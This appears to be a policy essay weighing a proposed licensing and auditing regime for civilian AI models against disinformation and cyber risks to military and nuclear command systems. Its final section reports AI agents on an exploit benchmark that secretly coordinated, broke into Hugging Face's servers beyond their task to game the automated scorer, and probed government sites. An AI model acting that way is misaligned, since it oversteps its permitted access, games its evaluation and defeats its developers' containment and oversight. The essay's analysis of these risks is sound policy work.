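# Licensing and auditing civilian AI models for risks to military command systems

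## The proposal and the argument for it

A government could use licensing and auditing to control the most capable AI models before the public can use them. Under licensing, a developer needs official permission to train, deploy or release a model. An audit is an independent examination of a model, or of its developer's safety practices, against stated criteria. People who call for AI licensing usually cite public safety in general, as Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did when he asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. A narrower argument is that a model built for civilians might help someone deceive a government in a crisis or break into military command systems.

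On 14 November 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that had released the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* that March, published Chaudhry and Klein's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. The brief ends with a call for an "auditing and licensing regime for advanced AI systems deployed in civilian domains". The regime would evaluate the risk that a system produces and spreads misinformation widely enough to escalate geopolitical tensions, and the risk that attackers use it to compromise military command and decision-support systems.

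Chaudhry and Klein's argument for licensing starts from the risk of nuclear war. They describe four ways in which AI could make it more likely: armed forces build AI into nuclear command; better surveillance convinces a state that its enemy can find its hidden missiles; attackers use AI against arsenals and command systems; and AI-made disinformation pushes leaders towards a strike. A government can set rules for its own command software and surveillance, but cyberattacks and disinformation can be produced with AI products sold to the public, so they argue that policies on AI in nuclear forces will not be enough alone.

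Licensing was meant to complement other measures. The six numbered recommendations before it are to limit AI in nuclear command and define "meaningful human control" there; require such control by law for any potentially lethal use of conventional weapons; renounce a nuclear first strike and expand crisis hotlines; lead international standard-setting; set strict procurement standards for military AI; and fund research on managing AI risk in nuclear command.

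Chaudhry and Klein give the licensing regime one closing paragraph. They name no threshold at which a system becomes "advanced", no test for either danger, no auditor, and no law under which an agency could refuse a release. That is normal for a short brief, but anyone who wants to judge the proposal has to fill in most of it first. They also write of disinformation, false content made or spread to deceive, when they describe the danger, but of misinformation, which covers false content whatever the intent, in the recommendation. Read literally, the recommendation would have an auditor count a chatbot's ordinary errors as well.

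### The terms

A command system consists of the people, networks and software that a military uses to receive information, make decisions and send orders. The command system for nuclear forces, which includes early warning of an attack, is called NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications). In the United States it supports the President's authority to order nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites some estimates that it comprises 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. It has to work at all times, including during and after an attack. It also has two conflicting jobs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) defines it as a "system of systems" that ensures authorised use while preventing unauthorised or accidental launches.

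The licensing recommendation covers military command in general, not just NC3. One reason, which Chaudhry and Klein give elsewhere in the brief, is that nuclear command is not fully separate from other military decision-making, so a failure in a conventional system can contribute to nuclear escalation.

A decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts or interprets information for a commander and may recommend actions. Such systems already analyse intelligence, generate target recommendations and present ranked courses of action, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*. They are attractive because commanders must combine a lot of information quickly when lives depend on the result, according to *AI for Military Decision Making*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An attacker who corrupts the information a system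 receives may therefore change what it recommends. Chaudhry and Klein think it unlikely that people would overrule an AI system that reported a nuclear launch, whether or not the report was true.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Laws identify these models either by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train them) or by what they can do in tests.

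*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief from Stanford University, distinguishes four regulatory duties that are easy to confuse. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Under a disclosure duty, the developer publishes information about the model, such as its performance or training data. Under a registration duty, it gives the information to a government regulator, and using unregistered models is sometimes banned. Under an audit duty, an outside examiner verifies, before or after release, that the model complies with a rule or standard. Under a licensing duty, the developer must apply for government approval and receive it before releasing the model.

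Chaudhry and Klein want the audit and the licence together. This is sensible because the agency would have little to base its decisions on without an auditor's findings, and the auditor could only publish the problems it found if no agency had the power to act on them.

### The argument in five premises

Chaudhry and Klein do not lay their case out step by step. A complete version of it needs five premises:

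1. Civilian models can produce the harm. They add something to what an attacker could already do, either by supplying false content that worsens a crisis or by helping with a cyberattack on a command system.
2. Rules confined to military AI do not reach these models.
3. Developers do not bear the full cost of the harm, so their own caution will fall short of what the public needs.
4. Tests can detect the dangerous capabilities before release.
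5. Withholding a model, or releasing it on conditions, lowers the risk enough to justify the cost.

Chaudhry and Klein argue for the first premise and assert the second without defending it. They leave the other three unstated, though a licence makes little sense without them. The argument also has to hold separately for disinformation and for cyberattack, and it could succeed for only one of them.

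**Whether civilian models can produce the harm** is a question about added risk, meaning what an attacker can do with a model that he could not do with a search engine, existing hacking tools and ordinary video editing. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a 2024 law review article by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, illustrates the question with an example from biology. Researchers at MIT had reported in 2023 that, within an hour, chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to students with no science background and explained how to generate them. Guha and colleagues got substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. Their comparison concerned the chatbots of 2023, but the same question applies to any later model. The best evidence that models add risk would be a real crisis in which AI-made content changed a military decision, or a trial in which attackers with a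 model got into a realistic copy of a command network and equally skilled attackers without one did not. The evidence against would be that commanders rely on sensors and channels that public content never touches, or that command networks offer an outsider no way in.

**Whether military rules cover civilian AI** can mostly be settled by reading them. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons systems, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it leaves out even the military's own decision-support software. Diplomacy has a similar gap. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) report in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* that negotiators largely excluded the weaponisation of civilian AI from the United Nations' Global Digital Compact because military uses were outside its scope, while the main talks on military AI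 dealt only with the military domain. But the harm could be prevented without rules that cover civilian models. Armed forces can harden their networks, and leaders can check a suspicious video over a hotline. Chaudhry and Klein also recommend better hotlines and research on verifying intelligence. If exercises showed that such defences stop nearly all AI-assisted attacks, it would still be true that military rules don't cover civilian models, but this would no longer be a reason to require a licence.

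**The claim about developers' costs** is the usual economic case for regulation. A company whose model helped to start a war could pay for only a small fraction of the damage, whatever a court decided. One way to test the claim is to look at how developers behave when caution would lose them sales or a lead over a rival. Boulanin and colleagues write that ChatGPT's release reportedly led Google and Anthropic to ship their own products sooner, and they fear a "race to the bottom" on safety. They also list twelve companies that have published frameworks for managing the risks of their models. These frameworks are weak evidence against the premise because they take little effort to write. It would be much stronger evidence if developers had repeatedly accepted such losses to contain a danger.

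**Detection before release** depends mainly on two methods, benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions or tasks. In red-teaming, experts or another AI system make an open-ended attempt to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. Licensing needs the results to predict what people later do with the model. OpenAI's early experience was discouraging. Before it deployed GPT-2 and GPT-3, its red-teaming concentrated on malware and misleading political content, but the misuse it later encountered included spam for a dubious medical product and racist role-play. A consistent match between test results and later misuse would support the premise. The premise would fail if models regularly passed and then turned out to be dangerous, or if examiners could not agree on what counts as a "dangerous capability", a term that Guha and colleagues say has no self-evident meaning.

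**The last premise compares benefits with costs.** Guha and colleagues count among the costs the months or years needed to set up an agency with usable standards, the burden on smaller developers, the safety research that a licence might impede, and the market power that it might give a few rich companies, some of which have asked for licensing. The benefit depends on what attackers do when a government withholds a model. According to a sceptical paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, no single jurisdiction can limit which capabilities exist, because researchers publish the knowledge and anyone can buy the computing power. Evidence that attackers switch to a foreign or freely downloadable model of about equal strength would support this view. The case for licensing would be stronger if attackers were much weaker with the next-best model, or if a few months' delay gave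 defenders time to repair the weaknesses that the new model can find.

### The same concern, with another remedy

The worry about civilian AI extends beyond one advocacy group. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink wrote their report for the independent Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in a joint project with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs that drew on more than 200 experts. They list influence operations and cyberattacks among the main misuses of civilian AI that can harm international security. In one of their examples, a fake audio clip from the last days of Slovakia's 2023 election campaign seemed to capture a pro-European candidate discussing electoral fraud. In another, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that criminals had used its Claude model in ransomware attacks to choose which data to steal and how much ransom to demand.

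Neither case involved a military command system. In the report's closest scenario, the link to such a system is indirect. A cyber incident paralyses much of a country, the public no longer trusts official information, and politicians call for action against the state they suspect.

The report also includes a survey of fifteen experts, who rated their concern about misuse from 0 to 5. Fourteen gave the maximum to political uses such as deception and persuasion, and nine gave it to cyberattacks. This is decent evidence that the concern is common among people who work on the subject, though the group was small and hand-picked. The survey provides little evidence about the danger to military command, which its questions did not single out.

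Boulanin and colleagues recommend "responsible innovation", in which developers look for harmful uses of their work in advance and adjust its design and release accordingly. In practice this includes testing models, filtering their output, limiting access to vetted users, and monitoring for misuse. Boulanin and colleagues do not trust companies to do this unaided, and call for minimum standards and internationally coordinated government action. They recommend that states provide education, public facilities for independent testing, and help for smaller companies. Although they accept most of what Chaudhry and Klein believe about the danger, the gap in the rules and the pressure of competition, they do not propose licensing or any other power to refuse a release.

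One possible reason appears in their account of the European Union. The EU left its code of practice for general-purpose models voluntary, reportedly in part because methods for evaluating and reducing the risks were too immature to mandate. Guha and colleagues likewise separate licensing from auditing. They doubt that licensing is workable, but they favour third-party audits under government oversight and a system for the government to collect reports of harmful AI behaviour.

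## How AI-made disinformation could affect a military decision

A fake has to get through five stages before it changes what an army does:

1. Someone makes it. It may be a text, a voice recording, an image, a video or an altered satellite picture.
2. It spreads in public, or someone plants it with a chosen target.
3. It reaches the people who decide. They may see it themselves, feel pressure from a public that has seen it, or read about it in a report by analysts who follow news and social media.
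4. It survives whatever checks those people make.
5. They act on it before anyone corrects it.

AI models mainly help people make disinformation and, to some extent, spread it. A government that checks information well can still stop the disinformation later.

### From the fake to the decision

Security analyst Herb Lin argues in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) that language models demand far less expertise than older ways of producing false content, and so increase the number of people who might try. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao et al., 2023) makes a similar point about deepfakes, realistic synthetic recordings of real people. Nearly any party to a conflict can now produce fake audio or video of its opponent's leaders. Forgery is an old practice, and AI mainly adds volume and the ability to imitate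 a particular person's face or voice.

An attacker can deliver disinformation publicly or privately. A public post can reach millions, but it also reaches fact-checkers and the government it misrepresents, which a private message avoids. Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Their 2025 study, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, warns that attackers could deceive or harass a nuclear force's staff through personal email, texts and calls that nobody else monitors. In a similar case in July 2025, someone used AI to imitate the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, in messages to foreign ministers, a member of Congress and a governor. *Deepfakes and the War on Trust*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, says the messages drew a few responses before security teams confirmed they were fake.

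Leaders also come across fakes on their own. Erin Dumbacher (2025), in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, notes that Donald Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. She also describes a less visible path through official reports. If American warning systems detect a threat, officials try to verify it with classified and unclassified sources, including satellite data on known military sites, foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news. They then decide what to report to their superiors. If they mistook a fake for real evidence, it would reach the president as a line in a briefing, without the oddities that might have made him suspicious of the original.

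How much checking happens depends on the time available. In the early Cold War the main threat was bombers. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, they were slow enough for American radar to give the president an hour or more of warning, and their own side could recall them. An intercontinental ballistic missile arrives within half an hour and cannot be recalled. In that time the defenders have to detect the launch, work out where the missiles are going, reach the president and, if he orders retaliation, get the order to the launch crews. The United States and Russia both keep forces ready to "launch on warning", which means firing after detecting incoming missiles but before they land. A leader who wants to do this has only minutes to judge whether the attack is real.

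US policy also lets the president wait until a weapon has hit, so the deadline for launching on warning is partly a choice. Launch on warning is the extreme case of time pressure. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may have days or weeks in other crises.

A government also has satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch and radars that track the missile, which give it much better evidence of an attack than public information does. A fake video doesn't affect either. An attacker who wanted a false launch to appear in the sensor data would need to carry out a cyberattack on the warning network, which is much harder than faking a video. If the sensors show nothing, an officer has a strong reason to discard the video.

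Sensors are much less useful for judging intentions. They can't show whether a foreign minister has threatened war, or whether a missile test is the start of an attack. Most of Dumbacher's examples involve this kind of judgment. An American leader watches a deepfake, then mistakes a Russian missile test for the beginning of an offensive, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on an ally. Public information matters more in these cases, but leaders usually also have more time. So the two conditions that would most help a fake succeed, a very short deadline and no independent check, don't usually occur together.

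A false alarm could follow a piece of AI-made disinformation. An officer who had just watched a fake video of an enemy president announcing a war might then read an ambiguous radar signal differently. NTI's *Deep Fakes and Dead Hands* raises a related worry that someone could plant deepfakes during a nuclear scare, such as Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018.

### What fakes have done so far

The clearest case of a fake changing military behaviour was a hoax phone call made without AI. On 28 November 2008, during the terrorist attack on Mumbai, a man telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, posed as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, and threatened military action. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, presidential staff skipped the usual checks on the caller because tension was high. Pakistan's air force went to its highest alert and flew patrols with live ammunition,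 and a security official spoke of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. A diplomat with knowledge of the calls confirmed the story to Reuters.

The scare lasted about 24 hours. Condoleezza Rice, then US Secretary of State, phoned Mukherjee in the middle of the night, and he denied making the call to Zardari. A year later, Dawn identified the caller as Omar Saeed Shaikh, a militant who had reportedly used a mobile phone in his Karachi prison cell, according to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*. Shaikh apparently made the call without voice cloning, which would make such a hoax easier today.

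In December 2016 a fake written news story prompted Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, to issue a nuclear warning. A website called AWD News had published an invented threat by Israel's defence minister to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The story contradicted itself, attributing the threat to the current minister in the headline and to a former one in the first paragraph. Asif believed it and tweeted that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too", according to Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016). NTI's *Fake News, Real Consequences* dates the tweet to 23 December. Israel's defence ministry replied on Twitter that the story was false. There is no sign that any forces were moved because of the story.

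AI-made fakes have mostly deceived the public. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many people shared a deepfake in which President Volodymyr Zelensky told Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, but Ukraine kept fighting. In May 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread from a Twitter account that seemed to belong to Bloomberg. The known damage was financial. The Dow Jones index fell about 80 points within four minutes, according to the NATO Association of Canada.

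The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was a harder test, because both countries have nuclear weapons and fakes were widespread. One deepfake showed a Pakistani general, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two aircraft. X users had shared it nearly 700,000 times by the time Bellingcat published *India-Pakistan Conflict* (2025), and several Indian media companies, including the broadcaster NDTV, had reported it as news. Fact-checkers exposed another deepfake, of Trump threatening to "destroy Pakistan", before it had much effect. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM published more than 30 checks of synthetic media in the months after the fighting began.

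One fake from that conflict did reach a minister. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that the *Daily Telegraph* had called his country's air force the undisputed king of the skies. The newspaper had published no such article, and the supposed front page appeared to be AI-generated, according to Geo News' *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force*. Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* says only that the page may have been AI-generated. The page was dated 10 May, the last day of the fighting, so Dar's mistake probably came too late to affect the conflict.

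The wars of 2026 have produced many more examples. Tuquero (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, described AI-generated videos of fictitious American soldiers, made during the war with Iran. US War Secretary Pete Hegseth said in March that Iran used AI images to "lie to their own people", according to GovCon Wire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts*. The videos and images were aimed at the public.

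Two other cases come closer to a command system. In June 2026 Russian sources began posting large numbers of AI-altered videos of troops raising flags over parts of Ukraine that Russia had not captured. Russian officials cited some of them as proof that the town of Kostyantynivka had fallen, according to OECD's *Russia Uses AI-Generated Fake Videos to Fabricate Military Success in Kostyantynivka* (2026), an entry with a machine-written summary in the organisation's AI incident monitor. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine* raises the possibility that certain units are using such videos to convince their own leadership that they have met the Kremlin's deadlines. If so, AI fakes may already be affecting Russian decisions, because commanders who think they hold a town will plan their next move accordingly.

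The other case is a video that Trump himself published in 2026. It showed a US attack on Kharg Island, Iran's oil-export hub, and nobody has confirmed that such an attack took place, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Video of False Military Attack on Iran's Kharg Island Shared by Trump* (2026), another machine-summarised entry. The monitor treats the video as a political threat, so the president was probably not deceived by it, and the people who had to interpret it were in Iran.

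As of October 2026, no publicly documented case shows AI-made disinformation changing a military decision. Governments keep many of these decisions secret, so an unreported case may exist. Still, armed forces have fought several conflicts amid large numbers of AI fakes, so the lack of a confirmed case is some evidence that such fakes don't easily change commanders' decisions.

The main evidence in the other direction comes from a NATO experiment with experienced planners. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, supplied a fake news video for it. The planners also had detailed, verified reports that the fictional region posed no imminent threat. By the company's account, they ordered military action there anyway because of the video. The company has a commercial interest in this result, and planners in an exercise risk nothing by ordering an attack. Even so, the exercise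 suggests that having a correct report doesn't guarantee that people will believe it.

### Dumbacher's case and the sceptics' reply

Dumbacher thinks the American system leaves too much room for a mistake of this kind. The president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone, and the forces are ready to carry it out, so misinformation that deceives him for even a few minutes could be disastrous. She does not expect advisers to catch every error, because research shows that people with an average familiarity with AI tend to defer to its output. She also thinks policymakers may trust what they see on their own devices over intelligence assessments. The military's own AI might also give a false warning of an attack, she worries, but preventing that is mainly up to the armed forces, which choose what to install.

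A sceptic could reply that leaders know public media are full of false claims, and that the worst false alarms began inside the warning systems. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a large Soviet attack, until officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of one. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American strike, and Stanislav Petrov, the supervisor on duty, judged the alarm false. Human error caused the first alarm and an equipment fault caused the second, and neither involved forged information.

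This answer works well for missile warning but covers little else. Zardari's staff took an unverified telephone call seriously, and Asif did the same with a website that contradicted itself.

Some disinformation also concerns events that have not happened yet, which no early-warning satellite or other sensor could check. In October 2022 Russia alleged that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material. The political scientist Polina Sinovets argues that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to promote the story and so justify in advance a possible Russian nuclear strike. As Drollette (2026) summarises her account in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, Putin hoped to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while he withdrew 20,000 to 30,000 troops from Kherson. However, a government hardly needs a commercial AI model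 to make such a claim, because its ministers can make it on television.

Distrusting every message would also be dangerous. The 2008 crisis eased partly because Rice could telephone Mukherjee and believe his denial. As voice cloning improves, officials will need a way to confirm true statements as well as expose false ones.

### Stopping the fake at the receiving end

Governments could concentrate on checking information when it arrives, whatever tool produced it. The 2008 call was a rough test of this approach. The same impostor also tried to reach Rice, but American checks on callers stopped him. Under Pakistan's own procedure, staff should have taken down the number and message, consulted the foreign ministry, involved the high commission and then called back, but Dawn's sources said they did none of this. Such a procedure costs little and works equally well against a human mimic, a cloned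 voice and a foreign model that no American regulator can reach.

A purely technical check would have failed because the caller ID showed a Delhi number. Pakistan's information minister said the call came from "a verified official phone number" of India's foreign ministry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008). Indian officials suggested that someone had manipulated the caller ID. This fits the argument in *Pyrite or Panic?* (Wilde, 2025) that institutional backstops against deepfakes are better than digital ones.

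Institutions also fail. Pakistan's staff dropped the procedure because of the crisis, when they most needed it. A hotline helps only if the person who answers knows the facts. An Indian diplomat told the US embassy on 1 December that Mukherjee had telephoned Zardari, and corrected herself two days later. Dumbacher wants better crisis channels between all the nuclear powers. By her account, Washington had a hotline to Moscow in December 2025 but none to Beijing.

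She also wants intelligence agencies to track where AI-derived information comes from and to tell policymakers when data is synthetic. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already adds a disclosure to reports with machine-generated content. She thinks officials should consider only verified and unaltered data in emergency conference calls. Detection software is a weaker defence, since the Institute for the Study of War expects Russian sources to keep adapting their methods to get past commercial detectors. Checking the source would not have helped much with the Kharg Island video, because it did come from the president and the Iranians still had to work out what he meant by it.

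The remaining remedy is more time to decide. Dumbacher suggests requiring a period for intelligence professionals to validate the information behind a nuclear decision, or requiring the president to confer with congressional leaders before a first strike. She thinks the delay is acceptable because the United States could still retaliate after absorbing an attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that a panellist at a Washington roundtable in February 2026 said responding slowly to a possible escalation can itself calm a crisis. The Future of Life Institute, which published the licensing proposal, co-hosted and funded the event, yet the five policy options in the summary do not include licensing civilian models.

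A country finds it harder to wait if it fears losing its weapons in a first strike. The Federation's report warns that AI surveillance could increase that fear by exposing hidden forces, which would push their owners to use them early.

I would expect these measures to protect formal decisions better than a rule about models could, but they leave some gaps.

A hotline between leaders does not reach members of the public who have just watched a fake general on the news, and their anger can push a government towards retaliation. Lin expects AI to overload analysts with false material. Officials below the top level also receive messages on personal phones, outside any call-back procedure.

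Regulation of AI products could make fakes scarcer or easier to recognise, for example by requiring developers to block imitations of serving officials, mark synthetic output and close accounts that run disinformation campaigns. These measures do not require a licence for frontier models. Such a licence would be poorly targeted, because imitating a voice convincingly does not take the most capable general-purpose model, and the two fakes that influenced officials most needed only a telephone and a web page.

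Boulanin and colleagues found that the companies behind the most advanced models routinely, though inconsistently, take measures against political misuse, while small and medium-sized firms commonly said such misuse was rarely a top priority. A licensing requirement for only the most advanced models would therefore fall on the companies that already do the most to prevent misuse. In the United States, it would also meet free-speech objections. The risk of disinformation better justifies modest duties on all sellers of voice, image and video tools than a power to block the release of frontier models, unless tests show that the newest models can deceive officials in ways that older ones cannot.

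## How AI-assisted cyberattacks could reach command systems

Officials who doubt a message can check it against their own sensors or call back over a secure line. A cyberattack can undermine those checks by reaching the machines that officials rely on. An attacker inside a command system could corrupt information, for example by changing a ship's position on a commander's map. The attacker could also delay a warning until it is too late to act, or stop orders from reaching a unit.

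How hard it is to reach a command system depends on where the attacker has to get in. Nuclear command has its own isolated networks, but the forces around it use ordinary military networks, which depend on commercial satellites, contractors and software companies. The officials who run these systems also have personal phones and email accounts.

### Nuclear and military networks

Isolated nuclear networks are the hardest layer to reach. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that many older American systems are analogue. Analogue equipment gives a remote attacker little software to attack. An air gap, which means that a network has no outside connection, adds protection but does not guarantee it, because software updates, spare parts and maintenance staff still have to cross the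 gap. In 2010 the Stuxnet malware compromised air-gapped centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

Wehsener and colleagues therefore think it wise to "assume breach" even in nuclear command. They also expect new vulnerabilities as the United States replaces analogue equipment with software. That work is at a fairly early stage, according to *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a workshop funded by the Future of Life Institute. This means designers can still decide which parts to keep isolated.

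The effect of cutting off a nuclear command network depends on how its owner has set it up. Some states give priority to preventing unauthorised launches, so their weapons will probably remain unlaunched if something goes wrong, and a cyberattack might paralyse the arsenal. Others worry more about losing the ability to retaliate. Their systems may have what the analysts Vipin Narang and Ankit Panda, whom Wehsener and colleagues quote, call a "tendency to fail-deadly", which means the same attack might trigger a launch.

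Much more is public about weaknesses in conventional forces. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed Pentagon tests from 2012 to 2017 in which friendly hackers attacked weapon systems still in development. The hackers found vulnerabilities that threatened the mission in nearly every major programme tested. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team could see the operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system. Several teams could copy, change or delete data. When one team imitated an attack by rebooting a system, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed.

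GAO did not name the weapons or report that a foreign state had done the same to them. Their makers could still fix the faults before the weapons entered service, and one system kept out remote attackers satisfactorily, though not people with physical access. But the tests were limited, and GAO thought the Pentagon probably knew of only a fraction of its vulnerabilities. The review also did not look closely at contractors' facilities.

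These findings support Chaudhry and Klein's worry about military networks, but they give less support to the licensing proposal. The testers mostly used simple tools, and one team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, which doesn't require a frontier model. A model would matter more against a system whose owners had already fixed the basic mistakes, or if it let one attacker work on many systems at once.

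The latest follow-up, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), found limited progress. Fewer of the largest programmes completed key cybersecurity assessments before the relevant milestones than a year earlier. Among programmes on a faster track, only 4 of 19 had completed or planned the recommended assessments in time, compared with 3 of 12 the year before. Most programmes also had no strategy for "zero trust", in which a network verifies every attempt to connect, even from inside the network. The programmes reported these figures themselves, and the figures reflect how carefully the Pentagon looks for weaknesses rather than how many weapons a hacker could take over today.

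Two of the programmes that plan to test late will replace the engines and radar of the B-52, a bomber with both nuclear and conventional missions. Each plans to run two key cybersecurity tests after production starts. Pentagon guidance at the time recommended running them during development, when faults are easier to fix.

### Satellites, suppliers and personal accounts

Armed forces also send information over networks they do not own. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled modems that linked several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe to KA-SAT, a satellite owned by the American company Viasat. The attackers got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and used the network's own management commands against the modems, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). The company had shipped nearly 30,000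 replacements by the end of March.

Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had compromised the satellite, its supporting ground infrastructure or customers' data. They hit a consumer section of the network that another firm ran on Viasat's behalf, and the company said that government users it managed directly were unaffected. Air & Space Forces Magazine, however, reports that some Ukrainian military users were affected. Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022) reports that contracts seen by Reuters showed KA-SAT had provided internet access to Ukrainian military and police units.

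The Viasat hack probably did modest military damage. Newspapers widely quoted Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, as saying there was a "huge loss in communications". In an interview published as Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, he later explained that he had meant the loss of a backup, and that the main services kept working. EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents, also rates the effect on military and police forces as limited. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, considers it plausible but unconfirmed that the outage worsened front-line communications, and says that traditional jamming gave Russian forces an edge in the battle for Kyiv. Ukraine's other communication channels seem to have protected it more than the security of Viasat's network did.

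An attacker can also start with a company that supplies the armed forces. He might steal a contractor's passwords or designs, or tamper with a software update before the customer installs it. GAO noted in 2018 that many weapon systems use commercial and open-source software and inherit its vulnerabilities. Wehsener and colleagues warn that defence contractors often have weak security, and cite the SolarWinds hack of 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in a widely used network-management product.

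In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for sharing documents, to break into many organisations. One was the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads but does not command them. The Energy Department, its parent, said the attack had affected a very small number of systems. Press reports at the time mentioned no known loss of classified information and no effect on nuclear command. The breach still shows that a flaw in ordinary office software can let intruders into a nuclear weapons agency.

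Officials' personal accounts are the furthest removed from the military's own defences. An intruder in an official's email could read his messages, lock him out in a crisis, or write to a colleague from his real address. Such a message would be more convincing than the 2025 imitation of Marco Rubio, which came from someone else's account. Stolen personnel and clearance records can also help an attacker choose whom to target, because people with security clearances staff command systems. GAO uses the 2014 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management as an example of poor detection. The attackers logged in with a contractor's credentials and stayed for at least 14 months. They took the personnel files of 4.2 million government employees and background information from the security clearances of 21 million people.

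### When nuclear and conventional forces share a system

Some satellites, sensors and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, an overlap analysts call entanglement. In a conventional war between two nuclear-armed states, one might disable a satellite that the other uses to direct its troops. If the satellite also carries nuclear orders or warnings, the victim's leaders will see their nuclear command weaken. The attacker may only want to slow the other side's tanks, but a state preparing a nuclear first strike would also want to disable the satellite, and the victim has no reliable way to tell which the attacker intends. Its leaders might put their nuclear forces on alert or, if they expect to lose them, use them.

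Cyberattacks make this problem worse because spying and sabotage can begin the same way. A technician who finds an intruder in a warning network may not know whether the intruder came to read data or to shut the network down at a chosen time.

Wehsener and colleagues think that future nuclear command systems may be more closely integrated with conventional ones, which would increase the number of shared targets. They warn that attacks on nuclear command could make commanders more willing to use their weapons before losing them. But they acknowledge that earlier studies had mostly theorised that such attacks would be escalatory, without establishing how escalatory or by what path. Leaders might equally wait, switch to a backup and call the other side.

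Even so, an attacker who never gets near an isolated nuclear network might cause a nuclear alarm by disrupting a shared system.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

Chaudhry and Klein wrote about people who would use AI to attack command systems. In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) broke into real systems without being instructed to, a possibility Chaudhry and Klein did not discuss.

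On 8 July OpenAI started experiments with tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained the ability to run their own code on its servers and began moving through its infrastructure.

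Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of the agents involved had received impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. In their recorded reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of the task.

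The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment from the company and wrote that, except where they noted it, the removals did not matter to their conclusions. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites over the summer. Probing means looking for a way in, whether or not the agents find one.

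Neither incident is known to have touched a command system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also taking a hacking test, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a model would act when someone uses it to write letters. But the attack does matter for the licensing proposal. A rule that only trustworthy customers may use a model would not have helped, because no customer was involved. A licence for public release would have come too late, since the attack took place during internal testing and one of the models was for internal use. The rule would have had to cover training or how developers contain their experiments.

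Auditors have to let a model try to break into computer systems to find out whether it can, and the Hugging Face attack grew out of such a test. A licensing agency that required more of these tests without strict containment could add to the danger it was meant to reduce.

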